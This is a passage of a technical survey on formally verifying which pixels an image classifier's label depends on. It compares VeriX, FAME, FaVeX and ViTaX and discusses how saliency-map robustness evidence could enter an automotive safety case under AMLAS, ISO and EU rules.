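| Share of the map on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, and a radiologist would probably find them more convincing. The three faithfulness tests gave conflicting results on whether the maps better show what the network uses. The insertion score improved, the deletion score got worse, and the test that removes whole regions showed no difference. The insertion and deletion results also varied by about 0.07 between the five splits of the patients, so their changes could be due to chance.

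Earlier research found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. If the network uses those parts, a map that concentrates on the tumour is less faithful than one that doesn't. Akter and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure consistency, localisation and faithfulness separately. They didn't measure consistency themselves, apart from showing a few examples, so we can't tell from their study whether the training achieved its immediate goal.

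### A procedure for checking the map

Saliency maps can still be useful. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that their maps had highlighted on chest X-rays, the predictions changed as expected from the maps. They showed this by testing particular maps on a particular network, and an engineer who wants to rely on a verified map can test it the same way before spending hours on a proof.

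In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a general framework for medical devices. They would test a map for consistency, then agreement with experts, then faithfulness, and finally usefulness to doctors. A map has to pass the first three tests before doctors spend time on it.

Comparing a map with experts' judgments before testing its faithfulness is risky for verification. If a classifier relies on a scanner's label in the corner of the image, a map that correctly shows this would fail the comparison, and the engineer might discard it. Lago and colleagues themselves note that a faithful map can reveal a flawed basis for a prediction. Verification should therefore test faithfulness first and compare the map with the object's outline last, as a test of the classifier.

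1. **Randomisation.** Replace the network's weights layer by layer and reject any attribution method whose maps barely change. Then train a copy of the network on images with a planted clue, such as a small mark that determines the label, and check that the map finds it. The planted clue is the more demanding test because the engineer knows the right answer.
2. **Deletion and insertion.** Record probabilities, try at least two ways of filling the holes, and compare the map with a random map, an edge map and a blob in the centre. A map that can't beat these controls provides no evidence about the basis. Repeat the test on darkened and shifted images, since a map may be faithful for the original image and misleading near the edge of the verified range.
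3. **Background replacement.** Keep the object and change what is behind it, as Xiao and colleagues did. If the map lies on the object but the label follows the background, the map is wrong.
4. **A second attribution method.** Choose one that works differently, such as RISE, which needs no gradients. Two gradient methods can agree because they share a fault.

Lago and colleagues set no pass thresholds, and there is no accepted standard for how large the difference in a deletion test must be. The engineer has to choose the thresholds before seeing the results and justify them for the application.

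If the plain gradient fails while another method passes, the exact search would verify the wrong map. The engineer can instead use the statistical certificates for RISE or relevance propagation, which cover a much smaller range, or verify only the label. If the gradient passes, difference maps are still better, because they require almost no extra computation and rule out the common function.

All four checks use a finite number of images and fillings, while the proof of attention robustness covers a continuous range. A map could pass at every darkening level the engineer tried and still be unfaithful at a level in between. Ruling this out requires a proof about the label itself, showing which pixels can change without affecting it.

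## Proving which pixels the label depends on

An engineer can study which pixels a label depends on without a saliency map. They hold some pixels fixed, let all the others vary by up to ε, and use a verifier to check whether the label can change. If it can't, the fixed pixels are enough to determine the label within that range. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents an algorithm for image classifiers based on this idea.

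### Sufficient sets of pixels

Let S be a set of pixels in an image x. S is sufficient for the label if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with x′_i = x_i for i in S, and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all other pixels i.

The set of all pixels is trivially sufficient, so only small sets are informative. A sufficient set is minimal if releasing any one of its pixels would allow the label to change. It is minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer pixels. (The literature calls these sets robust or abductive explanations.)

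VeriX finds a minimal set by trying each pixel once:

1. Fix every pixel and choose an order in which to try them.
2. Release the next pixel together with all pixels that are already free. Ask the verifier whether any change of up to ε in the free pixels can alter the label.
3. If the label can't change, leave the pixel free. Otherwise, fix it permanently.
4. Repeat until no pixels remain to be tried.

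The algorithm needs just one pass because later steps only add free pixels. This makes the label easier to change, so a pixel that failed once would fail again. For every pixel it fixes, the algorithm also returns an altered image with a different label, which the engineer can inspect.

The set of pixels is minimal only if the verifier is complete. If an approximate verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps the pixel fixed. The proof is still valid, but the set may be larger than necessary. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues found sets averaging 181 pixels with a complete verifier and 331 with an approximate one.

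### An example with four pixels

Suppose pixels 1 and 2 show the object, pixels 3 and 4 show the background, and their brightness is 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The classifier has two classes:

- score A = 4x₁ + 3x₂
- score B = 2x₃ + x₄ + 2

The scores are 3.5 and 3.05, so the label is A with a margin of 0.45. With ε = 0.1, the pixels can reduce the margin by at most 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Trying them from last to first gives:

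| Pixel tried | Free pixels in the query | Lowest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.35 | stays free |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 0.15 | stays free |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | −0.15 | fixed |
| 1 | 1, 3, 4 | −0.25 | fixed |

The sufficient set is {1, 2}, which is exactly the object. In the opposite order, pixel 1 stays free because the margin only falls to 0.05, but then no other pixel can be free, so the sufficient set is {2, 3, 4}. Both sets are minimal, although they have different sizes and share only one pixel.

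The second set contains the whole background, even though varying both background pixels together can't change the label. A background pixel in a minimal set is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on the background. It may be there only because the algorithm had already used up the margin on other pixels.

Each of the four pixels can also vary on its own without changing the label, since no single pixel can reduce the margin by more than 0.4. Releasing all four on that basis would be a mistake, because together they can reduce the margin by 1.0. *FAME* proves in general that separate tests can't justify releasing several pixels at once.

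VeriX blanks or inverts each pixel, measures how much the score changes, and tries the least influential pixels first. On MNIST, this order gave sets of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for random orders. Wu and colleagues suggest using a set's size as a rough proxy for how far to trust it. A small set is easier to read, but the four-pixel example shows that a larger set can also be valid.

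### Freeing the whole background

The engineer can check whether the label depends on the background without finding a minimal set. They can outline the object, let every pixel outside it change by up to ε, and run the verifier once. If the proof succeeds, no combination of these changes can alter the label. In the example, the lowest margin is 0.15, so the proof succeeds at ε = 0.1.

A single query also takes far less time than going through every pixel. For a traffic-sign classifier with about 106,000 ReLUs, Wu and colleagues needed 8.5 seconds per query on average with an approximate verifier, but about 2.4 hours for all the pixels of one image. The background query may return "unknown", since bounds loosen as more pixels vary, but the engineer finds out quickly.

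The reverse query is also useful. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "wolf" if 3x₃ + x₄ exceeds 2, where pixels 1 and 2 show the animal and pixels 3 and 4 show snow with a brightness of 0.9. The verifier can let the animal's pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and prove that the label never changes, which means the label for this picture doesn't depend on the animal.

A small ε can give misleading results for the same classifier. The snow produces a score of 3.6, and changing both snow pixels by ε lowers it by at most 4ε. For any ε below 0.4, the label can't change even if all four pixels vary. The minimal set is then empty and the background query succeeds, although the label depends only on the snow. Replacing the snow with dark earth of brightness 0.2 would change each snow pixel by 0.7 and lower the score to 0.8.

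Real classifiers also produce empty sets. For one MNIST "0", Wu and colleagues found that every pixel could vary at once without changing the label when ε was 0.01. They suggest plotting how the set grows with ε, which is more informative than a single set.

A very large ε creates a different problem. If every background pixel can take any value, the permitted images include ones with a much larger cat painted behind the dog, and a good classifier may reasonably label them "cat". With digits, the correct label can change even without a second object. The sufficient set that Wu and colleagues show for a "2" includes dark pixels on the left and in the middle. The classifier should depend on those pixels, because white strokes there could turn the "2" into a "0" or a "3".

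So a small ε doesn't cover a real change of background, while a large one covers images whose label should change. A better set of changes would include only plausible backgrounds, such as blends of the original background with a few real alternatives. Perturbation layers can express these blends exactly, but none of the papers on sufficient sets uses them.

A label proved stable for pixel changes within ε can still change when the pixels change by more. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. They kept the pixels in VeriX's sets and replaced the rest with pixels from images of another chosen class. The label changed to that class in 1% of trials on MNIST and 7% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The sets averaged 472 pixels on MNIST and 765 on GTSRB, so much of the original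 image remained.

Methods without proofs can do much worse. Anchors selects image segments that should almost determine the label. Wu and colleagues laid these segments over 1,000 other images from the same dataset. The label stayed the same across all 1,000 for only 37 of 100 MNIST images and 15 of 100 traffic signs. Their table lists VeriX at 100% in the same comparison, but that figure refers to its proof for changes of up to ε, which are much smaller than the replacements used to test Anchors.

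### Faster algorithms and larger networks

The original algorithm needs one query per pixel, and each query can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding one set of pixels took almost three minutes on the main MNIST test network, which had only 20 ReLUs.

*FAME* speeds this up by freeing many pixels at once. An approximate verifier computes a linear bound on how much each pixel could help each rival class. Each rival's budget is the margin it would have to overcome. If the free pixels' combined contributions stay within every budget, the label cannot change.

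In the four-pixel example, the contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the single budget is 0.45. The method frees the pixels with the smallest contributions first, so it frees pixels 4 and 3 and then stops. With several rivals, finding the largest group of pixels to free is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy rule that frees the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest. In a single round, this was 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver, and the sets were at most about nine pixels larger.

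The bounds are loose when every pixel can vary, so the method also limits how many undecided pixels may vary at a time. After each round, it keeps the decisions it has made, recomputes the bounds and tries again. For an MNIST network with convolutional layers, this reduced the set from 190 to 122 pixels.

FAME claims to find consistently smaller sets of pixels than VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that tests batches of pixels by binary search. Its own results support this for three of the four networks. The exception is the fully connected traffic-sign network, where FAME returned 333 pixels and VeriX+ alone returned 313, though FAME took 5 seconds and VeriX+ took 56.

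These averages leave out images whose label is robust to changes in all pixels, because their sets would be empty. The MNIST networks are also tiny, with 20 ReLUs each. FAME also reports sets for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, but notes that its approximation gets worse with depth.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested much larger networks. Their algorithm, FaVeX, starts with binary search, switches to single pixels once a batch of one fails, and reuses the verifier's work from earlier queries. When it looks for an image with a different label, it starts from the image that came closest to changing the label in the previous query and varies only the newly released pixel. On a 20-ReLU network for MNIST, FaVeX took 21 seconds per image, compared with 183 seconds for the one-by-one method, and found sets of the same size.

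Faster searching wasn't enough for a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard method spent about four hours on each MNIST image and fixed 452 pixels. It never found an image with a different label, so it fixed all 452 pixels only because the verifier had run out of time.

De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition. If the verifier reaches no result for a pixel, they mark it "unknown" but let it vary in later queries. Letting more pixels vary at once makes label changes easier to find. The time fell to about 74 minutes per image. Of the 457 pixels in the set, the search had found a label change for 207, and 249 were unknown.

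The proof still requires both groups to stay fixed. A pixel in the first group isn't necessarily essential, because the label change found for it also involves changing the unknown pixels, which might change the label by themselves. The split is best read as a ranking that depends on the verifier and the order of the pixels.

The table shows selected averages. The rows use different networks, values of ε and hardware, so they don't rank the methods.

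| Method | Dataset and network | ε | Fixed pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | MNIST, 20 ReLUs | 0.05 | 181 of 784 | 175 s |
| VeriX | GTSRB, small convolutional | 0.005 | 357 of 1,024 | 854 s |
| FAME | MNIST, small convolutional | 0.05 | 122 of 784 | 5.6 s |
| FAME | GTSRB, small convolutional | 0.01 | 322 of 1,024 | 7.4 s |
| FaVeX | MNIST, 100 ReLUs | 0.2 | 83 of 784 | 48 s |
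| FaVeX | MNIST, about 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 4,447 s |
| FaVeX | CIFAR-10, about 230,000 ReLUs | 0.063 | 733 of 1,024 | 6,533 s |

The figures for the largest networks come from three images each, and those networks were specially trained to be easier to verify. Even so, the sets cover 58% of the MNIST image and 72% of the CIFAR-10 image. Sets that large do little to narrow down which pixels the label depends on. For networks of this size, the single background query is probably more useful.

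### Proofs against one particular error

A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit of 60 is in far more danger than one that mistakes it for a "no passing" sign. Wang and colleagues designed their method, ViTaX, to prove that a chosen error, such as the first, can't happen when certain pixels change.

ViTaX ranks pixels by the gradient of the dangerous class's score. It then uses binary search to find, in a few queries, the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can vary by ε without giving that class the highest score. This took 12 seconds per image on MNIST and 47 seconds on GTSRB.

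The proof covers changes only to the pixels in the resulting set, with all the others held fixed. This is the opposite of a sufficient set, whose pixels stay fixed while the others may change. When Wang and colleagues held the ViTaX pixels fixed and replaced the others on GTSRB, the label changed to the dangerous class in 30% of trials.

They also count a small set as a good result, arguing that it isolates the weakness, even though it means the proof broke down after only a few pixels. The GTSRB sets averaged 31 features, against 121 on MNIST, which could equally mean that the traffic-sign classifier is more fragile.

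An engineer could combine the targeted approach with the background query by letting the whole background vary and proving only that the classifier never outputs the dangerous class. This is easier than ruling out every other class, and it doesn't depend on a gradient ranking.

EVA, an earlier related method based on verified perturbation analysis (Fel et al., 2023), combines formal and statistical techniques. FAME argues that such hybrids often lose the mathematical properties that make formal explanations valuable. Even if a map of important regions uses verified bounds throughout, it may not prove that any particular set of pixels is sufficient for the label.

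### Comparison with attention robustness

None of these methods handles semantic perturbations in its published experiments. VeriX, FAME, FaVeX and ViTaX all let the free pixels vary independently within a norm bound.

Wu and colleagues suggest that one of their results covers changes in brightness. They applied VeriX, with ε = 0.05, to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, and concluded that modest changes such as different weather would not compromise taxiing. This doesn't follow from the proof, which requires the pixels in the sufficient set to stay exactly as they are, because a change in brightness alters those pixels too.

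Attention robustness covers that kind of change but can miss a label's dependence on the background. The classifier that labels snow "wolf" passes because its saliency map stays the same as the snow gets darker. The background query detects the dependence on snow if ε is above 0.4, and returns an image in which only the snow has changed. Adding the same function to every class score can disguise a gradient map, but it doesn't affect this query because every image keeps its label.

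The advantage is reversed for a classifier that starts to depend on the background only as the light fades. In the earlier example with an object pixel o and a background pixel b, the scores were o and 0.1 + 2·ReLU(b − o + 0.5). At the original image, where o = 1 and b = 0, the background can brighten by up to 0.95 without changing the label, so the background query gives a reassuring answer for almost any ε.

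In an image darkened by 0.6, a background change of just over 0.05 is enough to cause an error. The saliency map shows the problem as soon as the darkening passes 0.5, if the threshold δ is strict enough. The background query shows it only if the engineer repeats the query on the darkened image.

A single query about the label can combine the two approaches. The verifier receives the darkening parameter and a separate variable for each background pixel, and must prove that the label stays the same for every combination of their values. With darkening of up to 0.6 and background changes of up to 0.1, the margin in this example falls to −0.1, so the proof fails and the verifier can return an image whose label changes. Neither the darkening alone nor a background change of 0.1 in the original image would change the label.

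This combined query needs an outline of the object and a justified ε, but no gradient, expected map or δ. It has hundreds of inputs instead of one or two, which is too many for exact search through activation regions. The engineer would therefore have to rely on approximate bounds and split the darkening range into small pieces. Nobody appears to have tested how large a network this approach could handle.

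## Using the results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor, who decides whether the system may go into service, needs to know which safety claim in that argument a verification result supports. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method starts from the hazards of the whole system and works down to requirements that engineers can check on the network itself.

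One example in AMLAS is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, its recognition component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct positions. This is translated into narrower requirements for the network, such as detecting a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and performing as required across the range of lighting that the car will meet. AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for each requirement, which can be a test instead of a formal proof.

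### A fragment for pedestrian recognition

Attention robustness applies to classifiers, not to networks that locate objects. So suppose another component crops the parts of the camera image that might show a person, and a classifier labels each crop "pedestrian" or "other". The classifier has a few hundred neurons and takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, because exact search rarely finishes on anything much larger. A real car would use such a small network at most as a second check. The numbers in this fragment are illustrative.

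The claim is that the classifier labels pedestrians correctly under these operating conditions:

- The car is 50 metres from a marked crossing, in dry weather, between sunrise and dusk.
- The pedestrian is fully visible and fills at least half the height of the cut-out.
- Fading light lowers every pixel value by at most 0.2, compared with a daylight image.
- Dirt on the lens brightens a fixed rectangle by at most 0.1.

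Six sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption to defend |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The classifier recognises pedestrians in daylight | Accuracy on images from crossings that the training data did not include | The images are representative |
| 2. The two parameters describe real dusk and real dirt | Photographs of one scene through an evening, with a clean and a dirty lens | Subtraction models fading light accurately enough |
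| 3. The label stays "pedestrian" over the whole range | Exact search for each sampled image | The images are representative |
| 4. The label depends on the person in daylight | At least 90% of the saliency map lies inside the person's outline | The map is faithful |
| 5. It still depends on the person over the whole range | An exact search that visits every region and finds that the map changes by at most 10% of its original total | The map is faithful throughout the range, and the 10% limit (δ) is justified |
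| 6. The car notices when it leaves the range | Tests of the light sensor and the dirt detector | The sensors work when the camera doesn't |

With only two classes, one difference map (the gradient of the "pedestrian" score minus the "other" score) is enough, and adding the same function to both scores doesn't change it. If the engineers use absolute values and the L1 norm, sub-claims 4 and 5 together guarantee that about 82% of the map stays on the person.

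The first three sub-claims support the main claim directly. If they hold, the classifier labels the sampled images correctly, whichever image features it relies on. Sub-claims 4 and 5 help extend that result to conditions that were not sampled. Suppose most pedestrians in the training data stand on zebra crossings, while most "other" images show open road. A classifier could learn to respond to the stripes, pass every test on well-painted crossings, and then miss a person where the paint has worn off.

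The safety case has to explain how a classifier's reliance on the wrong feature could cause harm. Hawkins and colleagues treat interpretability as a "soft constraint" and accept it as a safety requirement only when it is clearly linked to a safety outcome. For example, if the classifier relies on a crossing's stripes, the car could fail to brake for a person on a worn crossing. Engineers can test for this reliance by replacing the stripes with bare asphalt and checking whether the label changes.

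The assumptions in the last column need their own evidence. To show that the map is faithful, the engineers can use randomisation, deletion and background replacement tests. To justify δ, they need data showing that errors are rare when the map changes by less than 10% and a second perturbation is added.

Sub-claim 2 is easy to overlook, but AMLAS requires engineers to demonstrate that the formal model is valid. They could do this by placing a mannequin on the crossing and photographing it with a camera on a tripod. For each evening photograph, they would find the darkening parameter β that fits best and measure the difference that remains. If some pixels still differ by 0.03, the photograph isn't one of the darkened images the model can produce, so the proof doesn't cover it. Letting every pixel vary by up to a further 0.03 would cover it, but this adds 784 inputs to the search, which then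 has to rely on approximate bounds.

Hawkins and colleagues make a similar criticism of norm-based proofs. A proof that one image keeps its label under any change of less than 0.06 in its pixel values is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

### From one image to all images

Each exact search proves something about one image. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, lists this as a drawback of local properties, because the guarantee doesn't extend to other images, even in the same dataset. The engineers can't prove a property for every possible image of a pedestrian, because nobody can define in pixel values which images show one. They therefore have to combine proofs about single images with a statistical argument.

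Let p be the share of all images from the operating conditions that would pass. If the engineers draw n images at random, the chance that all of them pass is pⁿ. When all n do pass, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which pⁿ is below 0.05. The lowest value that remains is

p = 0.05^(1/n).

The table gives the result for several sample sizes. The totals are based on two hours per image, the time limit in the experiments by Munakata and colleagues, so they would be lower if some runs finished early.

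| Images, all of which pass | Share of images that would pass (95% confidence) | Machine-hours at two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | at least 95.1% | 120 |
| 299 | at least 99% | 598 |
| 2,995 | at least 99.9% | 5,990 |
| 29,956 | at least 99.99% | 59,912 |

A single failure among 60 images lowers the supported share to 92.3%, and claiming 99.9% with one failure takes about 4,740 images. A run that times out has to count as a failure because it doesn't verify the whole range. The published results fall far short of this standard. No more than half of the attention runs passed at any network size, and Munakata and colleagues didn't draw their images at random.

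The formula assumes that the images are drawn independently from the conditions of use. A hundred video frames of the same person on the same crossing provide little more evidence than one image. The verification team must also keep the sampled images from the developers, as AMLAS requires, because a developer who has seen them may fix the network for those images alone.

An overall share can also hide a group for which the classifier fails. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came almost entirely from men (93.6%). If a sample of 60 pedestrians had the same imbalance, about four of them would be women, and four passes out of four support a share of only 47%. The engineers need a separate sample for each group that might behave differently, such as children, wheelchair users or people in dark clothing. Supporting a share of 99.9% for each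 of five groups takes almost 15,000 images and 30,000 machine-hours. Any retraining changes the network, so all of these runs must then be repeated.

For this fragment, checking every possible image gives the same proof with much less computation. This is feasible because a camera that stores 256 brightness levels can deliver only finitely many images. If the program darkens a stored image by β and rounds to the nearest level, every pixel falls by the same whole number of levels until it reaches black. Darkening by up to 0.2 therefore produces 52 different images from each photograph, and adding dirt of up to 0.1 raises the number to about 1,400. Computing the label and the map for each one settles sub-claims 3 and 5 for every image that this camera model can produce. For 2,995 photographs, a graphics processor could compute the roughly 4.2 million maps in hours, because the network is small.

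Exhaustive testing on stored values also works for networks that are far too large for exact search. It becomes less practical with finer brightness levels (a 12-bit camera would give about 340,000 combinations per photograph) and with fractional shifts, where each pixel changes level at a different point. But an assessor who receives an exact proof for brightness and a patch should ask what the proof adds to an exhaustive test.

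Neither method reduces the number of photographs engineers have to collect, and neither gives an accident rate. If an image fails somewhere in the range, the scene it shows may never occur in use with the combination of light and dirt that causes the failure. But a fleet that passes 100,000 pedestrians a day could encounter up to 100 in the remaining 0.1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rest of the system. If a radar also detects people independently of the camera, the safety case can include a weaker requirement for the classifier.

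### What standards and regulations require

No current standard or regulation for cars, aircraft or high-risk AI appears to require a stable saliency map. Existing ones call for robust performance, and most let the engineer choose the evidence.

For cars, the two main documents are ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera, and directs manufacturers to look for the conditions that trigger them. It applies to many kinds of technology and doesn't prescribe an attribution method. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) deals specifically with AI. The final draft ISO voted on has sections on assurance arguments, categories of evidence, quantitative targets and the design of thresholds, all of which matter for the fragment above. Its scope excludes the details of particular methods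 such as deep neural networks, so a rule about gradient maps would fall outside it.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on formal methods, comes closest. It defines several properties that engineers can verify, two of which are relevant to this fragment:

- Stability means that the output stays the same over a stated domain. Engineers can ask whether it holds for a given range or how large the range can be, which is the question behind the search for a boundary.
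- Relevance concerns the order of the inputs by their influence on the output. One example in the standard is a check that the most relevant pixels lie on a particular part of the object, such as the wheels of a vehicle.

The standard requires ("shall") engineers to state a stability property when proving that a network still performs well on noisy inputs. For tasks that a person could also do, it recommends ("should") a relevance property. Recognising pedestrians is such a task, so the standard recommends checking what the network bases its label on, but doesn't require it.

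Attention robustness also differs slightly from the relevance criterion that ISO/IEC recommend. For the crossing, that criterion would require the influential pixels to lie on the person in every image of the domain. A classifier that always responds to the stripes satisfies attention robustness but fails the relevance criterion. Sub-claims 4 and 5 together come close to the relevance criterion, but sub-claim 5 alone does not.

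The rules for machine learning in aviation are not yet settled. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states in the foreword to the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning that the document is not yet definitive guidance. In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, the agency said a second proposal would connect these specifications to existing aviation rules. A third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, covers advanced automation, where the human user may not be present (EASA, 2026).

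In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operating domain. This includes robustness testing and performance monitoring. It describes explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand the system, which is a much broader idea than a property of a gradient. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), a joint project between EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, examined formal methods for assessing robustness and concluded that they need to scale better, especially to models with high-dimensional inputs such as images.

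Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law and requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. It mentions neither formal verification nor saliency maps. A separate article requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own sector's legislation, so Article 15's requirements would apply to the pedestrian classifier only through vehicle rules, much as EASA's proposals would apply them to aviation.

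The start dates of the duties for high-risk systems have also moved, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Consistent maps in medical imaging

The clearest call for stable maps is in the 2025 medical framework by Lago and colleagues, which makes consistency the first test a heatmap has to pass. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but their paper is a research proposal meant to start a discussion, not official guidance.

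Lago and colleagues illustrate the framework with a network that detects lesions in synthetic X-ray images of the breast. The test set had 150 images, half of which contained a lesion at a known position. They varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, then compared the heatmaps before and after. For rotation, they first turned the heatmap back to its original position, which follows the same idea as an expected map. The network's accuracy stayed stable, but the similarity between the heatmaps fluctuated notably. Munakata and colleagues warn about this pattern, which appears here in a different kind of network and with two class activation methods instead of the plain gradient.

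These tests cover only the doses and angles that the researchers tried, so they don't prove safety. Verifying attention robustness could replace them with a guarantee over a continuous range, if the network were small enough and the product used gradient-based saliency maps.

The reason for putting consistency first applies less well to a car. Lago and colleagues write for clinicians, who see a heatmap next to each diagnosis and may change their minds because of it. They cite research in which radiologists performed worse when shown computer-generated marks that were deliberately misplaced. An unstable map can therefore harm a patient even if the diagnosis is right, which makes the map's stability a safety property in itself. Nobody looks at a pedestrian classifier's saliency map while the car is moving, so its stability is at most indirect evidence about the label.

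### Do explanations count as safety evidence?

The argument for using saliency maps in a safety case is that tests and label proofs show only that a network has worked so far. ISO/IEC argue, in discussing relevance, that engineers who can show that a network performs well for the right reasons have justified its robustness, not just asserted it. A map can also reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as a reliance on road markings. After an accident, investigators need to know what the classifier responded to. EASA's concept paper has a section on explainability for development and for use after operations.

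Sceptics can reply that only a wrong label, not a wrong saliency map, can hurt a pedestrian. AMLAS makes performance and robustness requirements mandatory, while interpretability requirements need to be justified. The evidence that saliency maps are faithful is also mixed. ISO/IEC acknowledge that experts may disagree about which inputs are relevant, since two acceptable networks can rank their inputs very differently. They suggest a vote as one way to settle the disagreement. A persuasive map may also make an assessor more confident without making the system safer.

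The two sides are easier to reconcile if engineers give good and bad maps different weight. If a map highlights the stripes, they can remove the stripes and check whether the label changes. If it does, they have found a real fault, whether or not the map is faithful in general. A map that highlights the person is much less informative, because the map may be unfaithful or the classifier may respond to the wrong property of the right pixels.

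Saliency maps are therefore more useful for attacking a safety case than for supporting it. A good result for sub-claims 4 and 5 should never reduce the number of images that sub-claim 3 requires. An assessor can check this by striking out both sub-claims. The safety case is too weak if the rest of the argument no longer justifies putting the classifier on the road.

### Other uses of the results

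Choosing between two networks is less demanding than making a safety case. Engineers can compare how much darkening each network's maps tolerate. ISO/IEC allow such comparisons if the networks perform the same task and the criterion has the same domain and objective. For saliency maps, the threshold must also be relative to the length of each network's original maps, or the network with smaller gradients automatically scores better.

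The results can also guide the choice of test conditions. Field tests are expensive, and the number of combinations of light, dirt and position grows quickly. If slight darkening disturbs a classifier's map but only heavy dirt does the same, engineers can schedule more test drives at dusk. Munakata and colleagues recommend finding the riskiest perturbation separately for each network, because the same change can affect two networks very differently. The link between a disturbed map and later errors is unproven, but this is less of a problem here because a false lead wastes only some test time.

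The engineers can also use the sampling formula to set operating limits. They find the darkening level at which each of n random images first fails and take the smallest, instead of fixing the range in advance. If the smallest level among 299 images is 0.14, they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of images keep the property up to that level. They can then use the evening photographs from sub-claim 2 to convert 0.14 into a light-sensor reading. If the perturbation has two parameters, they need the distance to the nearest failure, because the outermost boundary can enclose areas where the property fails.

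Run-time monitoring is harder because the car has no daylight version of a dark scene to compare with. It can compute a saliency map for every frame with one backward pass and compare it with the previous frame's map, but this comparison misses slow drift and detects only sudden changes. If 0.5% of the map moves off the person in each frame, none of it remains on the person after 200 frames, which is less than seven seconds at 30 frames per second. Measuring the share of the map inside the person's outline detects this drift, but requires another component to draw the outline in poor light.

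False alarms are a second limit. At 30 frames per second, even one false alarm in 10,000 frames means one every five and a half minutes, too often for a car that brakes each time. Since nobody has measured how often a collapsed map precedes an error, engineers can't yet say how many real warnings they would get in return. Measuring the light level and the dirt on the lens is simpler, and sub-claim 6 requires it anyway.
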